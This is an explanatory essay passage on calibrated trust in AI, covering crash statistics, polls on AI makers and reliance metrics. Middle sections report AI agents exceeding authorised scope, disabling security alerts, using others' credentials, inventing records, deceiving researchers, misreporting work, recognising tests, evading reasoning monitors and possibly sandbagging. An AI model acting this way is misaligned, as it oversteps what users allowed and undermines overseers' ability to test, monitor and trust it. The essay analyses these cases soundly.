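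A safety record can also show that a driverless fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers without showing that it has fewer fatal ones. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. Over 50 million miles, they would have about 50 injury crashes. If a driverless fleet has 10 injury crashes and no fatal ones over the same distance, chance can't plausibly explain the difference in injuries. But human drivers would also have a 61% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. The fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower.

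Anyone who thinks this fleet injures people as often as human drivers do is therefore wrong. But no one has yet proved that it causes fewer deaths, so caution may be reasonable for someone who worries most about deaths.

The average human driver may also be the wrong comparison, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If a driverless car has half the average crash rate and a careful driver has a third of it, she is safer driving herself. But a driver who believes she is that safe may be overestimating her skill. If she needs a taxi, she should compare the car with the driver who would otherwise pick her up.

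Surveys on whether people are afraid to ride in a driverless car don't separate these reasons. A person can fear flying while knowing it is safer than driving, so fear alone doesn't show that someone has misjudged the risk. Respondents may also picture different things, such as a taxi with nobody at the wheel or a private car whose owner still has to watch the road.

CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), based on a March survey of 2,500 American adults, found that people who wouldn't want AI to drive their taxi or handle their finances were also more likely to oppose the military using it to analyse data. A taxi's crash record is poor evidence of how well AI analyses military data, so some of this opposition probably reflects a general view of AI that better driving would do little to change.

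Comparing people who have ridden in a driverless car with people who haven't can easily mislead us about whether riding builds trust. Suppose 200 of a city's 1,000 residents trust driverless cars. Half of those 200 take a ride, as do 5% of the other 800, and no one changes their mind. About 71% of riders would then trust the cars, compared with about 12% of non-riders.

| | Trust driverless cars | Don't trust them | Share who trust them |
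|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden in one | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Have not | 100 | 760 | 12% |

The riders' trust is 59 points higher although riding had no effect on anyone. Riders have to live in or visit a city where the service operates, so they may also differ from other people in age, income and familiarity with technology. To measure the effect of a ride, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group and later compare trust between the two halves, including people who declined.

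Even if riding raises trust, it may not improve calibration. If a car has one injury crash per million miles, a five-mile trip has a 99.9995% chance of ending without one. In a car ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 99.995%. A passenger can learn from a single trip how smoothly the car brakes and whether it finds her address, but she needs records from millions of other trips to judge how likely it is to injure her.

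## Trust in motives and makers: why more capability can lower trust

Crash records can show how safely a driverless car drives, but not what the company does with its log of where each passenger went. Better cars attract more passengers, and the company could do more with a log of more trips. So even someone who has no doubts about an AI system's accuracy may have reason to trust the system or its makers less as it improves.

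### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the distinction between ability, good will and integrity. Here, a system's "aims" are whatever it works towards in practice, whether or not it wants anything.

1. Whether a person should rely on a system depends on its aims and those of the people who control it, as well as on its ability.
2. A gain in capability is evidence of ability, but not of good aims.
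3. A more capable system can do more harm if those aims conflict with the person's interests.
4. The more harm it could do, the stronger the evidence of good aims the person needs before relying on it.
5. So if a system becomes more capable and the evidence about aims stays the same, someone who was right to rely on it may no longer be.

The conclusion is more modest than "capability lowers trust". Suppose an AI system saves its user B minutes a week if it and its maker act in her interests, and costs her H minutes if they don't. If q is the chance in any week that they don't, relying on the system pays off on average when:

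q < B/(B + H)

An assistant that drafts her emails might save her 10 minutes a week and lose her 190 at worst, so she should use it if q is below 5%. An agent that can also open her files and pay her bills might save her 100 minutes and lose her 9,900 at worst, which lowers the limit to 1%. If she puts q at 3% for both, she should use the assistant and refuse the agent, because the agent's job requires more trust than she has, even though she thinks no worse of its aims.

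The example depends on harm growing faster than benefit. If she could lose only 1,900 minutes to the agent, harm and benefit would both have grown tenfold, and the limit would still be 5%. Much of the extra harm also comes from the access she gives the agent rather than from its capability, since she could use the same agent and still pay her bills herself.

People have less control over how others use AI than over how they use it themselves. An employer can replace them with it, and a company can use it to study their behaviour, even if they never open a chatbot. They can't protect themselves from these harms by using AI less, so the aims of the people in charge matter more.

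### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers deny that a machine is the kind of thing people can trust. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from mere reliance. To trust someone is to depend on their good will towards you, which lets them hurt you if they have none. Kant's neighbours relied on his daily walk to set their clocks, but if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

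Baier also stresses that people who trust someone with something they value leave that person some discretion over how to look after it. Unlike a calculator, a capable agent that decides how to finish a task has a great deal of discretion, so relying on it resembles trust in this respect, even if it has no good will to depend on.

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to have feelings, and others require it to be something that can be held responsible. Ryan thinks AI meets neither condition. AI does satisfy accounts that treat trust as a rational prediction of performance, but he thinks these describe reliance. He warns that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

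Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues say in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a person trusts an AI system when she is vulnerable to its actions and expects it to keep a particular contract, such as giving accurate answers or protecting her privacy. Her trust is warranted only if the system's ability to keep that contract causes it. One test is whether her trust would fall if the system became worse at keeping the contract.

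Under this definition, a system can become more trustworthy for one contract and less so for another. An agent might finish more tasks than its predecessor but also open more files without permission. Users can see that it has broken the contract on file access without deciding whether it has good will.

Nobody can write down everything an agent must not do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts, where a person with good will and ordinary sense would have asked first.

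Much of this disagreement is about the word "trust", and the argument holds either way. If Ryan is right, the premises about aims apply to the makers and users of AI, and people need evidence that the system itself will behave predictably. His warning still matters in practice, because a customer who blames "the AI" for leaking her records may never ask who decided to store them.

### How capability changes the evidence of good conduct

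Capability can be some evidence of good aims. Some apparent failures of integrity are really failures of ability, which more capable models can avoid. A more capable model may understand better what its user wants, and a model that had interpreted the Slack instruction correctly would have left the alerts on.

OpenAI reports one large improvement of this kind. After its agents broke into outside systems, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

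That result is good evidence against the idea that more capable models must behave worse. It is weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra is safe to run unsupervised, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about and announced the result when it launched the model. The model could also score zero and still fail on rare occasions, especially if OpenAI ran few cases.

Capability can also weaken the evidence from such tests. An older model that never broke into a computer may have lacked the skill rather than shown restraint, so its record is no guide to what a successor with that skill will do.

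More capable models are also better at recognising tests. OpenAI explains that these models notice inconsistencies in made-up data and obstacles that look planted, so a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The effect on justified trust can be large. Suppose that 10% of models would exceed their permissions in real use, and that a test catches 90% of these and passes every other model. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being bad. If bad models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 30% of them, that chance rises to about 7%. Passing the test is now weaker evidence, so a user should trust a model that passes less than she would have before.

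Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is, though. In a study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about how someone might be evaluating them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests still helped compare models.

OpenAI gathers further evidence by monitoring models as they do real work. This covers more situations than tests can, but monitors miss some misconduct, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. OpenAI also gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. More capable auditors could presumably find more, so progress in AI can strengthen the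 evidence of good conduct as well as weaken it.

Outsiders have to trust OpenAI to audit its models thoroughly and publish what it finds. A customer can check an answer about tax law against the tax code, but she can't run thousands of audits on a model whose inner workings she has never seen.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers' own decisions are a useful test of the argument, because developers know best what their models can do. If they hold back a model they consider more capable, unfamiliarity with AI can't be the reason.

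In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks.

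OpenAI's public explanation was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done.

Neither account shows that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. It may have behaved about as well but failed to meet a stricter standard. Either possibility fits the argument, because a model that works longer without supervision has more opportunities to do damage and should meet a higher standard.

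The decision is also some evidence about OpenAI's motives. Giving up a release costs a company money, so it is more convincing than a statement of good intentions. But businesses don't want an agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. By then it had paused training of its most capable models and resumed after cutting off their internet access. In Baier's terms, this is closer to restricting the models than to trusting them, because it reduces what a model can do wrong in training without showing that the model would behave well with internet access.

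GPT-6.2 Astra's record on conduct is mixed. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes extensively from the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. On most tests of conduct, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

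The omitted obstacles matter because poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and tightened access to the versions with fewer restrictions, which reduces the risk from any remaining faults.

thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve and the level of conduct required rises. That goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI's study found that test awareness can also make models look worse than they are. His narrower point is sound: an unchanged score on conduct is less reassuring in a model that can do more and recognises more tests.

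He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests of dangerous biological knowledge and underperformed on them, deliberately or not. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in this area, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Differences between the tests could explain the gap just as well. But if a model can hide what it knows, its capability scores depend partly on its honesty, so its ability can't be judged separately from its integrity.

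### What people think of the makers

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Americans became more suspicious of the people behind AI, but their trust in AI-generated information barely changed. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said the people or organisations leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who said they do stayed at 5%.

The share who said they didn't know enough to answer fell from 54% to 46%, so many of the new critics may be people who previously had no opinion rather than people who once felt represented.

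Fear of job losses is one possible reason, and it would link distrust directly to capability. Over the same eleven months, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. An AI system threatens someone's job only if it can do the work, so a worker who notices that AI has improved has more reason to ask whose interests its makers serve. The poll can't show whether the people who became more worried about jobs were the ones who lost trust in the makers.

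People can also see good and bad motives in the same companies. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey of 2,064 adults about why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies want to gain more power and replace human workers, while smaller majorities said they want to advance science and medicine and make tasks simpler.

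Young adults are especially wary of individual leaders. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* describes a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. Asked whether they trusted technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, 65% said no for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, about 70% for Sam Altman of OpenAI, about 76% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company. The yes and no answers for Nadella add up to 100%, so respondents probably couldn't answer "don't know", and some of the distrust may come from people who had barely heard of the leader they were asked about.

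The meaning of such answers also depends on the question's wording. Acting responsibly is mostly a matter of integrity. But YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans in November about trustworthiness in general, so a respondent could give a low rating to a chief executive she thinks is honest but incompetent.

British polling complicates the idea that exposure to AI breeds distrust. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 50% for large technology companies in general. But among people who use AI every day, 41% had a favourable opinion of AI companies and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of people who don't use AI had an unfavourable opinion.

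Daily users are more exposed to these companies because they give them more of their work and personal information. But as in NORC's poll, people who already thought well of AI may be more willing to use it. Most people who had stopped using AI (69%) also viewed the companies unfavourably, which could mean that bad experiences lowered their opinion or that a low opinion made them stop.

### A reversal between the parties

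Rutgers asked Americans whether they were confident in AI "to act in the public interest". Overall confidence stayed at 46% from late 2024 to August 2026, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans reversed.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest, late 2024 (Rutgers) | 56% | 45% |
| The same, August 2026 (Rutgers) | 44% | 56% |
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 20% | 19% |
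| Very concerned about AI, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 49% | 28% |
| Want strict regulation of AI, August 2026 (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% |

If both parties had noticed the same improvement and responded to it the same way, their confidence would have moved in the same direction. The two parties also trusted AI's information almost equally in March 2026, so the reversal probably doesn't come from a disagreement about AI's accuracy.

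Capability could still have played a part. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in January 2025, and people may feel safer with a powerful technology when their own side is in charge. The same improvement in AI could therefore raise confidence among one party's supporters and lower it among the other's, consistent with the premise about who controls AI. The CBS News survey loosely fits this explanation, since most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

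These findings don't prove that politics caused the reversal. Rutgers used an online panel that was not a random sample. It also did not follow the same people over time, so some voters may have changed party but kept their views of AI. In the British poll, party made little difference to opinions of AI companies, so AI doesn't inevitably divide people by party.

The parties agree more on regulation. Among Republicans, 56% are confident in AI and 57% favour strict regulation, so at least 13% hold both views. The two are compatible, since someone may expect AI to serve the public interest because she expects the government to regulate it.

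### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. If the public judged AI mainly by its behaviour, trust should have fallen afterwards.

The polls show no clear fall, but they are poorly suited to finding one. Rutgers interviewed people between July 5 and August 1, while news of the incidents was still coming out. Quinnipiac University asked one relevant question well before and after the incidents. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between its March poll and the one it published on September 30, and the share who expected more good was 34% both times.

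That question is about daily life, and few people had any personal contact with the incidents. Someone could have concluded that AI companies are careless and still not have expected more harm from a chatbot that helps her plan meals. In the September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% did not have much, but there is no earlier result for the same question, so those figures don't show whether the incidents affected trust.

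Even after agents had acted without permission, 52% of Americans in one poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. The poll also found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such standards would give people evidence about conduct that doesn't depend on the developer's word, and greater capability can't provide that evidence.

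## Measuring and correcting over-reliance and under-reliance

Safety standards can make an AI system more trustworthy, but they don't ensure that users accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. To find out whether users do, researchers need to know the system's advice, the user's decision and the right answer.

A trust questionnaire does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Beltrão and colleagues tried to establish which scores on a trust scale are too low or too high, using surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about paying by face scan. Respondents watched a short video, rated nine statements about the technology and chose a phrase that described their trust, such as "I mostly trust it". The researchers used these phrases to divide the scale into four ranges. But the systems were hypothetical, so there was no record of their accuracy to show whether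 a score was too low or too high.

### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure behaviour instead. Each participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. They calculate two rates from the questions that only one of the two got right at first:

- Relative AI reliance covers questions that the person first got wrong and the AI got right. It is the share of these that she gets right in the end, so a low rate means under-reliance.
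- Relative self-reliance covers questions that the person first got right and the AI got wrong. It is the share of these that she still gets right in the end, so a low rate means over-reliance.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI system's help. On 30, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and she switches to the right answer on 24 (80%). On another 12, her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and she keeps her answer on only 3 (25%). Then a better model replaces the first, and she continues to use its advice in the same way.

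| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 50 | 58 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 (24 end right) | 35 (28 end right) |
| Person right, AI wrong | 12 (3 end right) | 4 (1 ends right) |
| Both wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Right answers, person alone | 62 | 62 |
| Right answers, AI alone | 80 | 93 |
| Right answers, person with AI | 77 | 87 |

Her final score rises by ten points, but she still gives up three out of four right answers when the AI contradicts them. The score hardly reflects this problem, since giving up all four would lower it only from 87 to 86. A manager who saw only the score might conclude that she had learned to use AI well.

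The new model also makes under-reliance her bigger problem, even though she follows bad advice and rejects good advice at the same rates as before. With the old model, she lost nine right answers by following bad advice and six by rejecting good advice. With the new one, she loses three the first way and seven the second.

Better models also make over-reliance harder to measure. With 3 right answers out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for her self-reliance runs from about 5% to 57%, and with 1 out of 4, from about 1% to 81%. Researchers would need about 300 questions to collect 12 such cases with the new model.

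Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may also change how they behave. They may defend an answer they have committed to, so they might accept more bad advice at work, where they usually read the AI's answer first.

### Following too often and following the wrong advice

The two rates together show how well someone tells good advice from bad. When the woman in the example disagrees with the AI, she follows it 80% of the time if it is right and 75% of the time if it is wrong, so she barely tells them apart.

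Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this failing from following AI too often or too rarely. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. They also work out the best score anyone could get by following the AI exactly as often as the person does:

loss from following too often or too rarely = ideal score − best score at the person's rate of following

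loss from poor discrimination = best score at the person's rate of following − the person's score

With the old model, the woman disagrees with the AI on 42 questions, follows it on 33 and ends up right on 27. Suppose a question's topic helps predict whether the AI is right. On 27 of the 42 questions, the topic suits the AI, which is right on 25. On the other 15, it is right on only 5. An ideal decision-maker would follow it on those 27 questions and ignore it on the rest, for 25 + 10 = 35 right answers. Someone who had to follow it 33 times could get 33 right at best. The woman therefore loses two right answers by following the AI too often and six by following it on the wrong questions. Following the AI on 33 questions chosen at random would have given her about 26 right answers, only one fewer than she got.

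This affects which remedies can help her. Suppose a warning makes her follow the AI half as often, whether it is right or wrong. Her over-reliance falls, with self-reliance rising from 25% to about 63%, but she also accepts only 12 good corrections instead of 24. Her right answers on the 42 questions fall from 27 to between 19 and 20. The warning helps overall only if following bad advice does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

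### Over-reliance in practice

Invented citations in court filings are a clear case of people accepting output they should have rejected. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 such incidents in a public database. Researchers can't calculate a rate of over-reliance from it, because it includes only filings where a court noticed the problem, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. The number may also grow because more lawyers use AI or because their opponents have learned to look for invented cases. Still, these filers had little excuse for not checking, since looking up a citation takes a few minutes and almost always settles whether the case exists.

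People may be unable to check whether answers to harder problems are correct. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the last. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who had solved it. Fewer people thought they could prove their solution correct than thought it was correct.

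These results show overconfidence, but they don't show that AI caused it. The study had no comparison group without AI, its participants changed between surveys, and it didn't record people's answers before they consulted ChatGPT. It also asked only ChatGPT users whether they thought their solution was correct, so the 34.6-point gap may compare different groups of people. 74% said they used AI for difficult problems, but only 48% did so for complex ones. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have come from people who would have done better with more help from AI.

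An experiment with deliberately bad advice gives clearer evidence of a causal effect. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants, who answered difficult questions and could say they didn't know. Every suggestion from the AI was wrong. People who saw the suggestions admitted ignorance much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, so carelessness is probably not the main cause. But because the AI was never right, the experiment can't show whether people would have distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. Someone used to a system that is usually right might reasonably have expected the same here.

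### Approving commands

Claude Code users are supposed to catch dangerous actions by reviewing approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that they approve 97% of these requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* reports that many users had already weakened or bypassed the checks in their settings.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of over-reliance. If 10 commands in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by including one in a session that each of 1,053 paid testers completed in a test environment. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) caught it. About 17% caught it when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 requests. Repetition may explain the drop, but not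 why about 83% missed the command early on.

If 10 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, a user who rejected 3% of all the commands but caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones would turn down nearly 300 harmless commands and still let through eight or nine dangerous ones. She would be both under-relying and over-relying on the agent. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different people, and users sometimes reject a harmless command because they have changed their minds about what they want.

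Testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own files, who might check commands more carefully. Anthropic published the figures when it announced that an automated system would review commands by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that customers use. That advice makes sense only if people pay more attention when requests are rare and important, which the 13.6% figure doesn't measure.

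### Advice on questions with no right answer

Researchers can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' rates when several answers are defensible, as is common in expert work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how much experts defer to an agent in such cases. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the study from October, explains that people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

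Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate how well an advisory programme worked for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The analysts made four choices, each between two reasonable methods, such as two ways to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which method Claude Code would favour. Its hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

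The analysts chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time, when 50% would mean it had no influence. Many had no firm view of their own, but the agent also influenced those who had already taken a side. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that these analysts changed sides in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

Most didn't acknowledge this influence. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. An employer who asks experts whether they made up their own minds may therefore get a misleading answer.

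The agent's effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. According to TecnoAndroid, this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069 on a one-sided test). The agent may have had more influence indirectly. Its randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, and because the sample was small, chance could account for part of the difference.

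The study has other limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* lists two limits that Anthropic acknowledges: it used a single task and deliberately gave the agents preferences. An ordinary agent might argue less firmly for one method, but its preferences would probably point the same way for most users, whereas the coin flips in this study cancelled out.

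The analysts' choices were reasonable, since both methods were sound every time. Working with the agent may have improved their analysis. Three of the 50 made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, although those 11 were less experienced. The study shows that a person's approval adds little independent judgment when it comes after seeing the agent's output, which matters most to organisations that rely on that approval as a check.

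### Disclosing limits and uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to tell people what a system can't do. In their experiment on skin lesions, Ventura and colleagues introduced the AI to five groups in different ways. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both kinds. The fifth group also saw both kinds, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot.

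Only this disclosure of limits reliably affected calibration, and only when people rated individual predictions rather than the whole system. The particular 15 cases they happened to see made considerably more difference than the introduction did.

Disclosing an AI's limits takes little effort, but it may only raise or lower people's overall trust. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with the AI's accuracy across the cases they saw. If people had trusted the AI too much, lowering every rating by the same amount would have counted as better calibration, even though it wouldn't have helped anyone identify the wrong predictions. Participants also gave ratings instead of making decisions, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure would have led them to reject bad advice or good advice.

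Information about individual answers has a better chance of improving discrimination. Every prediction in the experiment came with a reliability score, which showed how closely the image resembled the images the model was trained on. One prediction had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11, which was a good reason to ask a doctor before believing it. But all five groups saw these scores, so the experiment didn't test whether the scores helped.

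Steyvers and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that wording matched to a model's confidence can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A single figure for overall accuracy can't do this, because it is the same for every answer. People may also pay it little attention. Ventura and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy people observed often influenced them more than the stated accuracy. Stating uncertainty does create work, because someone has to deal with the doubtful answers.

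### Making people decide first

Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the person has given her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. But people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chooses features by user satisfaction might drop the ones that work best.

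Deciding first can improve discrimination because the model is more likely to be wrong when it disagrees with the user's own answer. In the example of 100 questions, the old model is right 86% of the time when the woman's first answer agrees with it and 71% of the time when it doesn't, so she can concentrate her checking on the disagreements. With the new model, these figures are 95% and 90%, so a disagreement is a much weaker sign of error. Deciding first is still just as much work, because she has to answer every question herself, and she may cling to a wrong first answer. It therefore becomes less worthwhile as the model's accuracy rises relative to the user's.

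Deciding first may also protect people less from an agent that argues its case. The analysts who had already taken a side still gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. However, they hadn't followed a formal procedure for deciding first, and some may not have held their initial view strongly.

### Feedback and notices about updates

Ventura and colleagues' participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since nobody told them which lesions were cancerous. But Holland and Neyedli's experiment showed that feedback isn't always enough either. Feedback that only shows how often a system fails can change overall trust, but to improve discrimination, it has to help people recognise which kinds of answer fail.

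Feedback also requires someone to establish the right answer, and serious errors may be too rare to learn from. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who reviews 50 a day will see one about every 20 working days, and she will probably miss it. An employer could insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands and tell her immediately when she approves one. This would give her more practice, but it would also interrupt her more often and might make her resentful. Airports train security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

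An update notice needs to be specific to be useful. If the developer told the invoice clerk only that accuracy had risen, her trust would rise, and she might stop checking altogether and miss all four errors a day. If the developer told her that the new version misreads foreign currencies, she would know which ten invoices to check.

To write such a notice, the developer would have to test both versions on the same cases and publish a list of what the new one does worse. This is easier for a system that handles invoices than for a chatbot, whose new errors may have no common feature that the developer could describe.

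### Teaching

Haritz and colleagues want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal of teaching about machine learning. In their example, students sort animal cards by physical features, draw the sorting rules as a tree and then write the rules as a program. They start with a ready-made sorting game, then modify it and finally create their own. This is meant to help students understand why a model fails, so they can judge when it is likely to fail again.

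Few existing lessons go that far. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. Almost 60% of the entries on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only had students press buttons or use a finished model. Two had them create something open-ended.

The argument for AI literacy lessons draws on educational theory and reviews of such lessons, which doesn't establish that they improve calibration. The evidence cited on AI literacy gives some reason for caution. Knowing more about AI tends to lower people's trust in systems whose workings they can't see, while seeing practical value in AI tends to increase reliance, but neither change shows that people got better at judging individual answers. A student who understands a sorting tree may be no better at spotting an invented court case, and lessons about one model's weaknesses can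 go out of date with the next release.

### Widening delegation one task at a time

An organisation can also keep a record of how well a system does each type of task, and use that instead of users' general impressions to decide how far to rely on it. Staff check everything at first. Once the record for one task is good enough for the stakes, they check only a random sample of that task but still check everything else. A good record on summaries doesn't count towards approval for payments, which guards against the misplaced transfer of trust that Biswas and colleagues observed.

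Random checks have to continue because the model may change. Suppose staff check 10 of every 100 answers on a task, and an update lowers the success rate from 95% to 70%. The next 10 checks have a 62% chance of finding at least three errors, compared with about 1% if nothing has changed. A single error would be weak evidence of a change, because 10 checks would find at least one about 40% of the time even at the old success rate. At two minutes a check, this takes 20 minutes per 100 answers.

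This approach helps people rely on AI more for tasks it does well and less for tasks it does badly, without requiring them to sense which answers are wrong. It helps less within a task, where an overall record can hide a group of hard cases. It is also impractical for work so risky that staff would need thousands of checks before they could review less. For that work, people have to keep reviewing each case or not use the system.

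People may also review better if they see fewer, more important decisions. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. That suggests they engage more with a plan than with each command in a long series. But a high rejection rate doesn't show that they rejected the right plans, and a sensible plan can still contain a dangerous command.

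### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All of these remedies assume that people should match their trust to a system's performance. Benk and Sokol accept this assumption only for problems with clear boundaries. They contrast such problems with what decision theorists call large-world problems, in which some of the options, outcomes or goals are unknown or even unknowable. In large-world problems, a researcher who asks only whether someone was right to follow the AI may miss the harder question of whether that person was solving the right problem.

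They also point out that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. Their hiker at the fork in the path could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Even with perfectly calibrated trust in the tool's estimate of distance, she wouldn't know which to do. And an AI system can change what a person wants during the conversation, which shifts the standard for judging its advice.

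Ziyang Guo and colleagues respond by defining calibration more rigorously. Benk and Sokol reply that this framework works only once the problem is settled, because it assumes that researchers know how much each outcome is worth. It leaves out cases like that of the cooperative's analysts, where no level of trust in the agent would have been "correct" for a choice between two reasonable methods, even though those choices may have decided what the analysts recommended.

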